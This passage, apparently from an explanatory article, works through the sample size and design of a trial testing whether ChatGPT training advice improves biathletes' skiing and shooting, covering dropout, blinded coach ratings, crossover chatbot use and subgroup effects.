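The sample size depends on how much athletes' progress varies. For the eight rivals compared earlier, the change between Vuokatti and the Paralympics had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the standard deviation in the trial were 2 points, researchers would need 16 × 2² = 64 athletes per group to detect a 1-point difference. To allow for 15% dropping out, they would need to recruit about 75 per group, or 225 across the three groups. Detecting a 0.5-point difference would take four times as many.

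Only 17 vision-impaired men started the Paralympic sprint, so a trial this large would have to recruit mostly athletes without disabilities. Para athletes could take part, but there would be too few to analyse separately with any confidence.

Biathletes could also provide evidence on shooting. Researchers would need about 6,700 shots per group, or 90 from each of 75 athletes, to detect a fall in the miss rate from 5% to 4%. In practice they should collect several times more, because some athletes improve much faster than others for reasons unrelated to the trial. All the shots should come straight after hard skiing, as in a race.

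The researchers should keep every conversation with ChatGPT and record which advice the athletes followed. Coaches could then rate the plans without knowing how the athletes had performed, and the researchers could check whether athletes who received better advice improved more. The researchers should also record illness, injuries and missed sessions, because preventing one bad month could help an athlete more than slightly improving the interval sessions.

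Some people in the usual-coaching group would probably use a chatbot anyway. The main analysis should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because regrouping people by chatbot use could mean comparing keen athletes with less keen ones. If many people broke the agreement, the trial would underestimate ChatGPT's effect and would need to be larger.

The benefit may also depend on how much coaching an athlete already has, and someone who sees a coach every day might gain nothing. Testing whether the effect differs between well-coached and poorly coached athletes usually takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect, or around 900 here. A smaller trial could recruit only athletes who see a coach once a week or less, since they have the most to gain. If ChatGPT made no difference to them, it would be unlikely to help athletes who get more coaching.
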